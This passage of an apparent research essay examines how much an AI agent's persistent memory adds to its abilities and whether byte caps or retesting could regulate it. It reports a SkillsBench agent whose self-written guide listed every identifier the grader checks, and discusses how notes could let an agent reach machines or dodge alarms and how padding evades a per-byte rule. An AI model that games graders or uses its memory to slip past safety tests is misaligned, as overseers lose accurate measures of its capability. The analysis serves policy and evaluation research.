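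Four of the five models improved, but every interval includes zero. The model that wrote the notes could also see the description of the task they were for, which is an unusual advantage. When four existing memory systems had to build and choose the notes themselves, eleven of twelve combinations of system and model scored below the empty store.

### Splitting a raw gain

The next table uses invented numbers for an agent that attempts 200 tasks.

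| Condition | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no store | 80 | 40% |
| Full instructions, empty store | 104 | 52% |
| Full instructions, irrelevant text of equal length | 100 | 50% |
| Full instructions, the agent's own notes | 122 | 61% |

The raw gain is 21 points, from 40% to 61%. Better instructions account for 12 of those points and memory for the other 9. Irrelevant text lowers this agent's score by 2 points, so it scores 11 points higher with its notes than with filler. A developer who reported only the top and bottom rows would attribute all 21 points to memory, more than twice what it added.

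The two effects do not always add up. An agent may benefit from a stored program only if its prompt tells it to run stored programs, and that instruction is useless until the store contains one. To detect this, an experimenter would also have to test the notes with the plain prompt.

Real comparisons have the same problem, as with Dynamic Cheatsheet on equation balancing. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) compares two memory methods that run on different agent software. Without memory, the two agents scored 79.8% and 72.0% on the same DeepSeek model. The researchers conclude that the two methods' memories helped by comparable amounts and that most of the gap in the final scores came from the software.

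### Other reasons a score can rise

Extra attempts can look like learning if the memory system gets several tries at each task and the comparison agent gets one. *Memory as Belief* (2026) gave every method three attempts and used the same judge to choose among them. Its own method still performed best, so the advantage did not come from extra attempts. Access to code execution should also be equal. An agent with a stored Python program and an interpreter will beat an agent with neither, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the program unless both agents have the interpreter.

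Notes can also contain answers. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote itself a guide to repairing a web page while working inside the environment used for grading. The guide named the faulty components and listed every identifier that the grading program checks. The agent passed every time with this guide, while a general guide from human contributors never led to a pass. Agents can also store solutions if test items repeat. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), agents built up their stores on 200 household tasks and 400 shopping tasks, then were tested with the stores frozen on 402 separate household tasks and 4,055 separate shopping tasks.

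The order of tasks matters because an agent can save an early mistake in its store, where it can affect every later task. In *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026), every method starts with an empty store and gets the tasks in the same order. That makes the methods comparable, but measuring how much a result depends on the order would require running the tasks in several shuffled orders.

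A store can't help much on tasks the model already solves almost every time without it. In 42% of the cases in which *VibeMemBench* tested existing memory systems, the model had solved the task in all four runs without notes, so notes could lower its score but not raise it. *VibeMemBench* found that notes hurt in these cases and helped where the model had failed at least one run. Chance would produce part of this pattern even if the notes did nothing, since a model that was lucky four times in a row will tend to do worse the next time.

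Li and colleagues adjust for the ceiling by reporting the share of the remaining failures that disappears:

*g* = (score with skills − score without) / (1 − score without)

A rise from 40% to 52% and one from 90% to 92% both give *g* = 20%. The formula would also make a change of one or two tasks look large for a model that already solves nearly all of them.

Finally, identical agents get different scores. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, two runs of one configuration scored 56.0% and 54.8%, even with the model set to be as repeatable as possible. Between identical runs of another model, about 32 of 168 tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. The paper therefore withdrew its claim to beat a rival method by 1.2 points and called the result a tie.

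### Skills written by people and by agents

Skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can open when it needs them. Skills written by people are not persistent memory, because the agent did not write them, but an experiment can compare them with an empty store in the same way. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance and cybersecurity. Each combination attempted each task three times without skills and three times with skills that human contributors had supplied for that class of problem. The skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, though average scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks.

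In three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills. It studied the task and wrote instructions in one session, then attempted the task in another session with only those instructions.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

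The self-written skills lowered the score every time, but not only because they were bad. In most of the Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened them. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skills used up effort that the task needed. Other skills were simply wrong. One told the agent that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent calculated a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. (The grading program later accepted that interpretation as well.)

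The experiment also provides little evidence about learning over time. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent wrote its skills after seeing the task and used them immediately, so the skills did not condense experience from earlier tasks.

Other results on the same benchmark are less discouraging. *SoK* (2026) reports that self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points in an earlier version. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent scored 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with self-written ones, 56.4% with curated ones and 60.7% with skills that an automatic procedure had repeatedly improved. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Still, the comparison within *Skill∞* shows that text without a human author can help more than text from experts.

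The curated figures probably overstate what skills add in ordinary use. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load and pick out the useful ones from distractors. The form of the text matters too. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared skills with workflow descriptions made from the same records of past work. Agents solved 61.9% of tasks with the skills, 55.9% with the workflows and 59.1% with neither.

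### Context files in software projects

Many software projects contain a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of every session. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as an agent's persistent long-term memory. Developers write some of them, and agents generate others by looking through the project.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested generated and developer-written context files with four pairings of agent and model. They used 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written a context file. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the standard tasks and by 2% on the new ones, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Chance could explain all three differences. Generated files had a clearer effect on cost, making each task 20%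 to 23% more expensive.

The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. A file can therefore change how an agent works without changing how often it succeeds, so an agent with a memory contribution near zero may still behave differently than it did in its original tests.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 288 scored runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with the whole file in its prompt. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents failed because of mistakes in design or programming, not because they lacked a fact about the project. Six of the 15 tasks both agents attempted were of middling difficulty for only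 one of them. A small benefit cannot show up on a task that an agent always or never solves, so a test set that is informative for one agent may be much less so for another.

### Whether information in the store changes later behaviour

An average score does not show whether an agent can use a particular thing it has stored. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, propose standards for claims that a system remembers what it learns after release. They focus mainly on test-time training, in which a model's weights change during use, but also discuss agents that keep notes.

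Their framework distinguishes three levels of evidence. The weakest shows that a system has adapted to a stream of text or a kind of task, for example by predicting the next words better. Stronger evidence shows that the system has stored information in some internal form. To claim that a released assistant has memory, a tester must show that the original text still changes the assistant's behaviour after it has left the context. For a fact, the tester should ask about it directly, in different words and after a delay. The tester should also check that a correction replaces the old fact and leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and compare the result with keeping the fact in a searchable store. For a stored procedure, the tester should measure later performance, including on tasks that differ from the original ones.

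Song and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models made-up access codes and updated a small set of added weights with one training step. The models then assigned a higher probability to the right codes, but when asked for the codes, each model produced none of them in 48 attempts. A stronger update of the smallest model raised direct recall to 72.9%, but the share of unrelated checks the model passed fell from 97.9% to 9.7%.

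Keeping the codes as text worked better. With a simple keyword search, the smallest model answered all 48 questions correctly. But when Song and colleagues added decoy entries that resembled the questions more closely than the right entry did, the search never ranked the right entry first.

### Why gain per byte is a poor number for a rule

The gain per byte, which is the memory contribution divided by the size of the store, depends heavily on the choice of tasks. This matters because a regulator might want to combine the two measurements in this way and limit the result. GPT-4o's saved program was largely responsible for a gain of 80 points on the Game of 24, and such a program fits into 350 bytes, which gives about 0.23 points per byte. If the same puzzles made up one per cent of a broader test and the program did not help with the rest, the gain would be 0.8 points, or about 0.002 points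 per byte. The gain can also vary with the difficulty of the tasks. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, expert-written skills raised the pass rate on hard tasks by about 4 points and lowered it by almost 3 on easier ones.

What the store adds also depends on the model and the software around it. In tests by Li and colleagues, the same curated skills added 25.7 points for GLM 5.1 and 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, about a sixfold difference in gain per byte. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent that kept its whole skill library in the prompt solved 65.6% of customer-service tasks. With software that controlled when skills were added, it solved 83.6% and started from a prompt 2,642 tokens shorter.

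Dividing the total among individual notes does not work either, because each note's value depends on the order in which the agent writes them. Suppose two notes contain the same fix, which solves ten tasks out of a hundred. Whichever note the agent writes first adds ten points, and the other adds nothing. An experimenter could average over every possible order, but with twenty notes that would require testing more than a million combinations.

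The gain also doesn't grow steadily with size. Li and colleagues found gains of about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length skills and 0.7 points on tasks with the longest skills, although the last group had only five tasks. Experiments that vary the size of a single store are better evidence. A rule based on gain per byte would also be easy to evade, since a developer could halve the gain per byte by adding enough blank lines to double the file's size.

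### Testing the agent again with its store

A more direct rule would set a threshold on measured ability. At intervals, the developer would freeze a copy of the agent's store and run the agent on a fixed set of tests twice, once with the copy and once with an empty store. If the store added more than, say, five percentage points on a test of breaking into computers, the developer would have to repeat the full safety evaluation or remove some notes. The rule should probably also limit the total score, because an agent that rises from 85% to 90% is far more capable than one that rises from 5% to 10%, even though the store added the same amount.

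*VibeMemBench* comes close to the measurement that such a rule would need, but it was designed to find out whether memory helps with programming and does not set a threshold. Some of its authors work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen3.8-Max, one of the models they tested with frozen notes. They left out the Claude and GPT models because of the cost.

A threshold would also have to allow for uncertainty. Kimi K2.7 Code gained 4.5 points in that study, which is under a limit of five, but the interval around that estimate extends to 9.5. A cautious rule would apply the limit to the upper end of the interval, giving developers a reason to run larger tests, though Kimi's result already took 888 runs and about 1.4 billion input tokens.

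Khatri estimates that an experiment needs about 120 to 200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Detecting a five-point difference would take roughly four times as many. He says that repeating the same tasks barely helps, although in his own simulation, increasing the repeats from three to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point difference from 13% to 58%.

Running 200 tasks with three attempts each costs $780 at $1.30 per run, which is about what Gloaguen and colleagues paid for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a context file. The developer needs to test the empty store only once for each model, but every user's agent has a different store, and testing 10,000 of them would cost $7.8 million per round. Testing a random sample of 100 would cost $78,000, but could easily miss a rare store that makes an agent dangerous. The tester would also have to handle users' private notes,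 and each result would apply only until the agent next edited its store.

The test's most serious weakness is that it measures the store's effect only on the tasks it includes. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measured the effect of individual memories on questions they could help answer and on similar questions they could not. A memory improved the result in 36% of the relevant cases and 6.8% of the others. So a note about a server's unusual port number would add nothing on a standard programming test, even if it let the agent reach a machine it otherwise couldn't.

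The tester could read the store and write tasks to match, but every store would need new tasks, and a note's possible uses are not always obvious. The agent may also fail to open its notes during the test but open them later in real use, as the unread skills in the SkillsBench audit suggest. Forcing the agent to load the whole store would reduce that risk, but irrelevant notes could lower its score.

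## How a large fixed model turns a few bytes into a large change in behaviour

Nous Research's sample note about a server's unusual port number can be very short. The model's training already covers what a port is, how to log in remotely and what to do afterwards, so the note only has to supply the number. Notes about strategy can work the same way. If a model already has most of an ability, a brief hint may be enough to make it use that ability reliably, so a tight memory limit can still allow a large change in behaviour.

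### Conditional description length

A library with about a million books can give each one a 20-bit shelf number. Someone inside the library can use those 20 bits to get a book's full text, while someone outside needs the millions of bits of the text itself. The length of a message therefore depends on what its receiver already has. An agent's receiver is its fixed model, and the conditional description length of a behaviour is the number of bits needed to specify that behaviour given the model.

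Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this idea into a measurement. They define the complexity of a task *T* as the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches a chosen score δ. They then give the program access to a model's weights, θ, and ask for the shortest program again:

*C*(*T*, δ) = min { length of *P* : score of *P* ≥ δ }

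*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = min { length of *P* : score of *P* with access to θ ≥ δ }

A program that solves school mathematics problems without a language model would have to include its own knowledge of English and arithmetic reasoning, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can call a model needs to include only what the model lacks. The difference in length between the two programs is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

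No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for short programs and use the length of the shortest one they find as an upper limit. They count the program's code and any data inside it, but not the standard Python libraries. They also use the model to compress text. A passage to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so wording that the model predicts with high probability adds almost no bits.

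With a 4,358-bit (545-byte) program, Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Without such programs, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The models had learned mainly to continue text rather than answer questions, so part of the gain presumably came from showing them what an answer should look like. By bit count, Hermes Agent's notes file could hold four 545-byte programs.

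Among the very shortest programs, those that contained a prompt did best. A few hundred bytes of text can therefore be effective, but the information in text is hard to measure. The same advice can take fifty characters or five hundred, and a file's size usually overstates how much information it carries for the model. Small updates to a model's weights are easier to measure. If a researcher changes a model only by adding thirteen trained 16-bit numbers, training has contributed exactly 26 bytes. Such updates are not text memory, and the agents described so far don't write them, but they are useful evidence of how much a few bytes can change a model's behaviour.

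### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained such an update for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion weights. Most of these weights sit in large tables called weight matrices. Full training adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves each matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin, trained matrices. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about three million numbers for a model with 8 billion weights.

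Morris and colleagues' method, TinyLoRA, trains far fewer:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + … + *vᵤPᵤ*)*V*ᵀ

The matrices *U*, Σ and *V* come from the fixed model. They describe the directions in which *W* acts most strongly, and Morris and colleagues keep only the top two. The matrices *P*₁ to *Pᵤ* are small grids of random numbers that stay fixed during training. Training sets only the numbers *v*₁ to *vᵤ*, which determine how much of each random grid to add. Different weight matrices can share the same *v*, so thirteen numbers are enough for the 196 relevant weight matrices in Qwen2.5-7B if about fifteen matrices share each number.

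Each of the thirteen numbers sets the strength of a fixed, arbitrary change to many parts of the model at once. Training searches for a combination of values that happens to help.

To find it, Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. The model went through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems three times, making four attempts at each one per round. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, and the training algorithm adjusted the dials to make successful attempts more likely.

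Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91% with thirteen numbers and to 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, but accuracy reached only 83% with thirteen numbers and 84% with 120.

In a second experiment, they trained the model on 8,523 harder problems and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised its average score from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training thirteen numbers (26 bytes) raised it to 50.1%, about two thirds of that gain, and training 196 numbers (392 bytes) produced 87% of the gain.

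### Why rewards may need less room than worked solutions

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can work with such small updates because a reward carries little information, but all of it is relevant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model has to predict every word of a worked solution, including the phrasing and the order of harmless steps. Nothing in the text marks which parts matter for the answer, so the update has to fit all of them into its limited capacity.

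In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only new information is whether each one succeeded. The results of *k* attempts at a problem provide at most *k* × *H* bits, where *H* is the entropy of the reward, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. If the model succeeds 76% of the time, *H* is about 0.8 bits, so four attempts provide at most about 3.2 bits. Over many attempts, training keeps reinforcing the features of solutions that go along with success, while random differences in wording cancel out.

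This could explain why reinforcement learning needs less room than supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why 26 bytes are enough. The GSM8K training run involved 90,000 graded attempts, which could provide up to 90,000 bits of reward, but the update holds only 208 bits. The rest of the explanation must be what the model could already do. Morris and colleagues propose that its weights already contain the necessary knowledge and that only its style has to change, for example towards longer solutions.

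Their comparison also does not isolate the amount of information, because supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate solutions it had not written. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training the model on its own outputs might work differently.

### How well the result holds up

The 15-point gain on GSM8K depends heavily on how one tests the untrained model. In the second experiment, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training thirteen numbers raises it to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores for that experiment from another group's work, which may have used a different prompt or a different method of extracting answers. A smaller Qwen model shows a similar gap, starting below 60% in one test and at 76% in the other. The difference in test conditions therefore accounts for about 12 points for the larger model,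 nearly as much as the 26 bytes seemed to add.

The harder tests are better evidence of a real effect. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, thirteen numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%.

The choice of model also matters. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, in which case the trained numbers might partly help it recall them. Meta's Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers to perform as well as Qwen, and barely improved with fewer than five.

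*How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports an independent test with more models. On Qwen2.5-7B, very small TinyLoRA updates kept a large part of the gain from ordinary LoRA. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, they changed accuracy on the two main tests by at most 1.9 points. Llama and Mistral had room to improve, since a much larger LoRA update raised their GSM8K scores by about 19 points. The researchers conclude that TinyLoRA's random directions apparently did not include a useful one for these models. A different encoding might still find a short update that works, so the result doesn't prove that Llama or Mistral needs a long one.

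Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the answers, can fail when updates are too small. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already had extensive training in reasoning. Full training raised its average score from 40.5% to 44.9%, but VeRA, which trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices, raised it to just 40.7%. This is weaker evidence against TinyLoRA than it seems, because Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the numbers) for updates of very different sizes, while Morris and colleagues tried seven rates at each size and kept the best.

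The figure of 26 bytes also excludes the random grids and the code that applies the update, which the receiver needs. Both can stay the same for every task, and a computer can regenerate the grids from a short starting number. Morris and colleagues also searched for good settings, such as how many matrices should share a number, and the 26 bytes don't include that choice. Identifying one of a thousand possible settings would add only about 10 bits to the message.

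The more important omission is the search for the right 208 bits, which took 90,000 attempts in each GSM8K run, plus the runs at other learning rates. A size cap does not restrict this kind of search. An agent can likewise try a hundred approaches to a problem and save one line about the one that worked.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Other researchers have since used the method elsewhere. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses it to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the small size of the updates to calculate formal guarantees about performance on new problems.

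### Existing ability or new learning

If thirteen numbers can take a model from mediocre to good at mathematics, the model probably had most of the skill already. Bringing out an ability that a model already has is called elicitation, as opposed to adding information that it lacked. Researchers often test for elicitation with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the trained model does better on the first attempt, but the original model solves just as many problems when both get many attempts, then training has mainly raised the probability of solutions the original model could already produce.

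*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern and concludes that the trained models' reasoning abilities stayed within the limits of the original models. In some cases, after training, models could even solve a smaller range of problems when given many attempts.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5% of its attempts succeeded, so these were not rare lucky guesses.

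Du and colleagues also examined how short training changed another small Qwen model internally. It mostly strengthened signals for arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. When they added those signals directly to the untrained model, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. This score counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required format. Without the format requirement, accuracy changed much less, so most of the gain came from putting answers in a form that the grading program accepts.

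Several other studies from 2026 found that reinforcement learning makes a simple change to the weights. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a LoRA update trained to imitate a reinforcement-trained model on just 100 problems matched that model's accuracy. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that keeping a single direction of change in each weight matrix preserves most of the performance. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, interpret similar findings as a sign that training makes a model better at producing solutions already within its reach. These results support the idea that training elicits existing abilities, but they don't show that an update of a few bytes is enough. The LoRA update in the first study had 0.27% to 0.49% as many numbers as the original model, which means millions for a model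 with billions.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability. Du and colleagues trained their model for another 2,000 steps after its progress seemed to stop. Its accuracy, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. They also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

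*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason why standard training often fails to increase a model's reasoning capacity. If a model never solves a problem, it earns no reward, so training has no successful attempt to reinforce. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems that require a new way of thinking. The researchers argue that a curriculum, which controls the order of training problems, can overcome this.

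Short training runs on mathematics seem to elicit existing abilities much more than they teach new ones. This may not hold for agents. The 2025 study suggests that its result may arise because the models did not interact with an environment that could supply new experience. An agent that explores a company's network gets plenty of new experience, and its notes may record facts, such as access codes, that elicitation could not bring out.

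Eliciting an ability that a model already had can still be dangerous. A model that finds a working attack once in 64 attempts will probably trigger alarms before it succeeds, while a model that finds it on the first attempt may not. If a short note can cause that change, a safety test of the agent without the note would underestimate the danger.

### The behavioural rate

Researchers can also start from the other end, by training an ordinary update and compressing it until the improvement disappears. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, did this with LoRA updates for models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They saved each compressed update as a file, loaded it back into the fixed model and measured how much of the gain remained:

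retained gain = (*L*₀ − *Lᵣ*) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L*₀ is the fixed model's prediction error on text it did not see in training, *L* is the error with the full update, and *Lᵣ* is the error with the update compressed to *r* bits per number. The behavioural rate is the smallest *r* that keeps at least 90% of the full update's gain. David and colleagues calculate *r* by dividing the size of the compressed file, in bits, by the count of numbers in the original update.

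An experiment with Mistral-7B shows why it is better to measure behaviour than how accurately the compressed file reproduces the original numbers. At about one bit per number, a simple compression method kept 86% of the update's gain on GSM8K. A second method produced a file of about the same size and reproduced the numbers slightly more accurately, but it kept only 3% of the gain because it had removed parts of the update that looked unimportant but mattered. Small changes to an update can therefore have large effects on behaviour, just as deleting the first word of the note about sudo can.

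A smaller update can work better than a large one. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on correct answers paired with explanations from other problems, which lowered its GSM8K score from 77.6% to 23.7%. After they compressed this update, the model scored 82.9%, better than with no update. Compression weakened the harmful parts of the update more than the useful ones.

The rate depends on both the training data and the model. To keep 90% of the gain from the same mathematics data, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per number and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, needed 1.03. The two models have the same architecture, so their updates contain equally many numbers, and these rates correspond to files of roughly 2 and 5 megabytes. Of three datasets, one on labelling items in financial reports had the lowest rate for six of the seven models, but the mathematics data had a lower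 rate for Qwen2.5-7B.

These files are roughly 80,000 and 200,000 times as large as Morris and colleagues' 26-byte update. David and colleagues trained full-size updates with supervised fine-tuning, then compressed them, and required the compressed versions to still predict the text of worked solutions well. Morris and colleagues searched for a tiny update from the start and judged it only by whether the model's answers were correct. Each study shows that a given size is enough for its purpose, but neither finds the smallest size that would work.

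### What the same cap permits in different models

The model that receives the bytes supplies most of the content, so the same number of bytes can change some models more than others. The following table uses Morris and colleagues' results on the six mathematics tests, with each trained number taking two bytes. The last column shows how much of the gain from full training the small update achieved.

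| Model | Size of update | Average before | Average with update | Average after full training | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32 bytes | 32.7% | 37.1% | 48.0% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 504 bytes | 32.7% | 45.0% | 48.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 bytes | 40.3% | 50.1% | 55.2% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 392 bytes | 40.3% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 87% |
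| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 bytes | 37.2% | 43.7% | 59.5% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 784 bytes | 37.2% | 52.8% | 59.5% | 70% |

An update of 392 bytes achieved 87% of the possible gain in one 7-billion-parameter model and 29% in another of the same size. As in David and colleagues' experiments, the model specialised in mathematics needed the larger update. This may be partly because it had more to gain from full training.

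A model's earlier training can make an even larger difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared two stages of Olmo3-7B. After its initial training on large amounts of text, the model needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best GSM8K score. After it was trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved its score. The further training included GSM8K's own training problems, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who switches from the initial version to the version with further training may greatly increase what an agent can do with 1.25 kilobytes, without changing the cap.

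Morris and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family needed fewer trained values to come within 5% of full training's performance. They suggest that models with a trillion parameters might need only a handful of trained values for many tasks.

The trend is plausible, but part of it may come from how it was measured. Larger models do better on GSM8K before any training, so they start closer to the target. In the second experiment, a target of 95% of the fully trained 7B model's score would be 87.1%. The untrained model already scores 88.2%, so it would meet that target without any update.

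The share of the possible gain is a fairer measure, and it also favours the larger model. In the table, the 7B model achieved 66% of its possible gain with 26 bytes, while the 3B model achieved 29% with 32 bytes. The experiments with mismatched explanations offer some indirect support. David and colleagues compressed the harmful updates to their strongest single direction at one bit per number. The compressed updates achieved 9% of the gain from ordinary training on correct explanations in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 46% at 1.5 billion, 78% at 3 billion and 96% at 7 billion. But the files grew with the models, and all the models were from the Qwen2.5 family. The failures with Llama and Mistral show that family and training can matter more than size, and none of these experiments included a model near a trillion parameters.

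A regulator who wanted to allow the same amount of change in every agent would therefore need a different cap for each model, and a new one whenever a developer replaced the model. David and colleagues tried to predict the behavioural rate from the training data and the model before training. Their best measure ranked datasets well for the first two models but failed on others. The regulator would have to find each cap by experiment. Even if the experimenters found no harmful message under 500 bytes, a better search might.

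## What a limit of n bits guarantees mathematically

A mathematical proof, unlike an experimental search, can cover every message of a given length at once. A cap of *n* bits limits how many behaviours a memory can select, how much it can raise the chance of success, how much information about the past it can hold, and how far results on old examples can differ from results on new ones, but none of these bounds limits how capable the agent can be.

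These guarantees all assume that only the memory store changes between sessions, while the model, the tools and the surrounding software stay the same. If the agent can also leave a file somewhere else, the bits in that file count toward n too.

### Counting the possible behaviours

A store of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible contents. With the model fixed, each one determines the agent's behaviour, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, including the probabilities if it acts partly at random. Different contents may lead to the same behaviour, so the agent has at most 2ⁿ possible behaviours. If the store may also be shorter than *n* bits, it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 possible contents, one fewer than a store of exactly *n* + 1 bits.

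Ten bits allow 1,024 behaviours, and a developer could test every one before releasing the agent. The 26-byte update for Qwen2.5-7B selects among about 4 × 10⁶², far too many to test. For Hermes Agent's 17,600-bit notes file, the number of possible contents has 5,299 digits.

The count doesn't measure how good the best of these behaviours is. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every question about breaking into computers if its store contains a 0, and to answer like an expert if it contains a 1. This one-bit store selects between two behaviours, as the bound allows, but the difference between them can be as large as the model's training can make it. Two behaviours also count separately even if they differ only in a comma.

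### Guessing the stored bits

The count becomes more useful in combination with probability, because an agent without memory can guess what its notes would have said.

Suppose an agent with an *n*-bit store succeeds at a task with probability *p*. Take the store away and let the agent toss a coin *n* times, then use the result as if it were its notes. Whatever the real notes would have been, the coin tosses match them with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and when they match, the agent does exactly what it would have done with its memory. So the guessing agent succeeds with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ × *p*. If *q* is the best probability of success that any agent without memory can achieve with this model, then *q* is at least that high, and therefore:

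*p* ≤ 2ⁿ × *q*

The argument also works for average scores, as long as scores cannot be negative. It holds no matter how cleverly the agent chose its notes or how long it spent on them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general result of this kind for a problem in statistics. When analysts reuse the same test data, earlier results influence which hypotheses they try next, and they may settle on a hypothesis that fits only those data. If the earlier results fit into *k* bits, the probability of such an error is at most 2ᵏ times the highest probability it could have with results fixed in advance. The same proof limits an agent's probability of success when the agent's memory takes the place of the earlier results. Bits from separate sources add up, so two stores of 5 bits each allow a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

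The bound is most effective in cases like guessing a random four-digit code. There are 10,000 codes, so an agent with one attempt and no memory succeeds 0.01% of the time. If it has seen the code but can keep only 5 bits, its chance rises to at most 32 × 0.01% = 0.32%. It can reach this limit by dividing the codes into 32 groups, storing the number of the right group and always trying the first code in that group, which works for exactly 32 of the 10,000 codes. With 13 bits the limit is 81.92%, and 14 bits are enough to store the whole code.

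The bound depends on what the agent could do without memory. If the lock allows three attempts, the agent's chance of opening it without memory is 0.03%, and 5 bits can raise that to 0.96%. If the lock allows unlimited attempts, the agent needs no memory to open it.

The number of bits that would permit near-certain success is small even for very unlikely feats:

| Best chance of success without memory | Smallest cap that permits 99% |
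|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 19% | 3 bits |
| 1% | 7 bits |
| 0.01% | 14 bits |
| One in a billion | 30 bits |
| One in a trillion | 40 bits |

Forty bits are only five bytes, while Hermes Agent's notes file has 17,600 bits. For a memory that size, the bound rules anything out only if the chance of success without memory is below about one in 10⁵²⁹⁸. Reproducing a long random file is that unlikely, but few tasks people would give an agent are.

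The row for 19% corresponds to GPT-4o's rise from 19% to 99% on the Game of 24. Two bits would permit at most 76%, but three would permit up to 100%. This argument therefore could not have ruled out that gain under any practical size cap.

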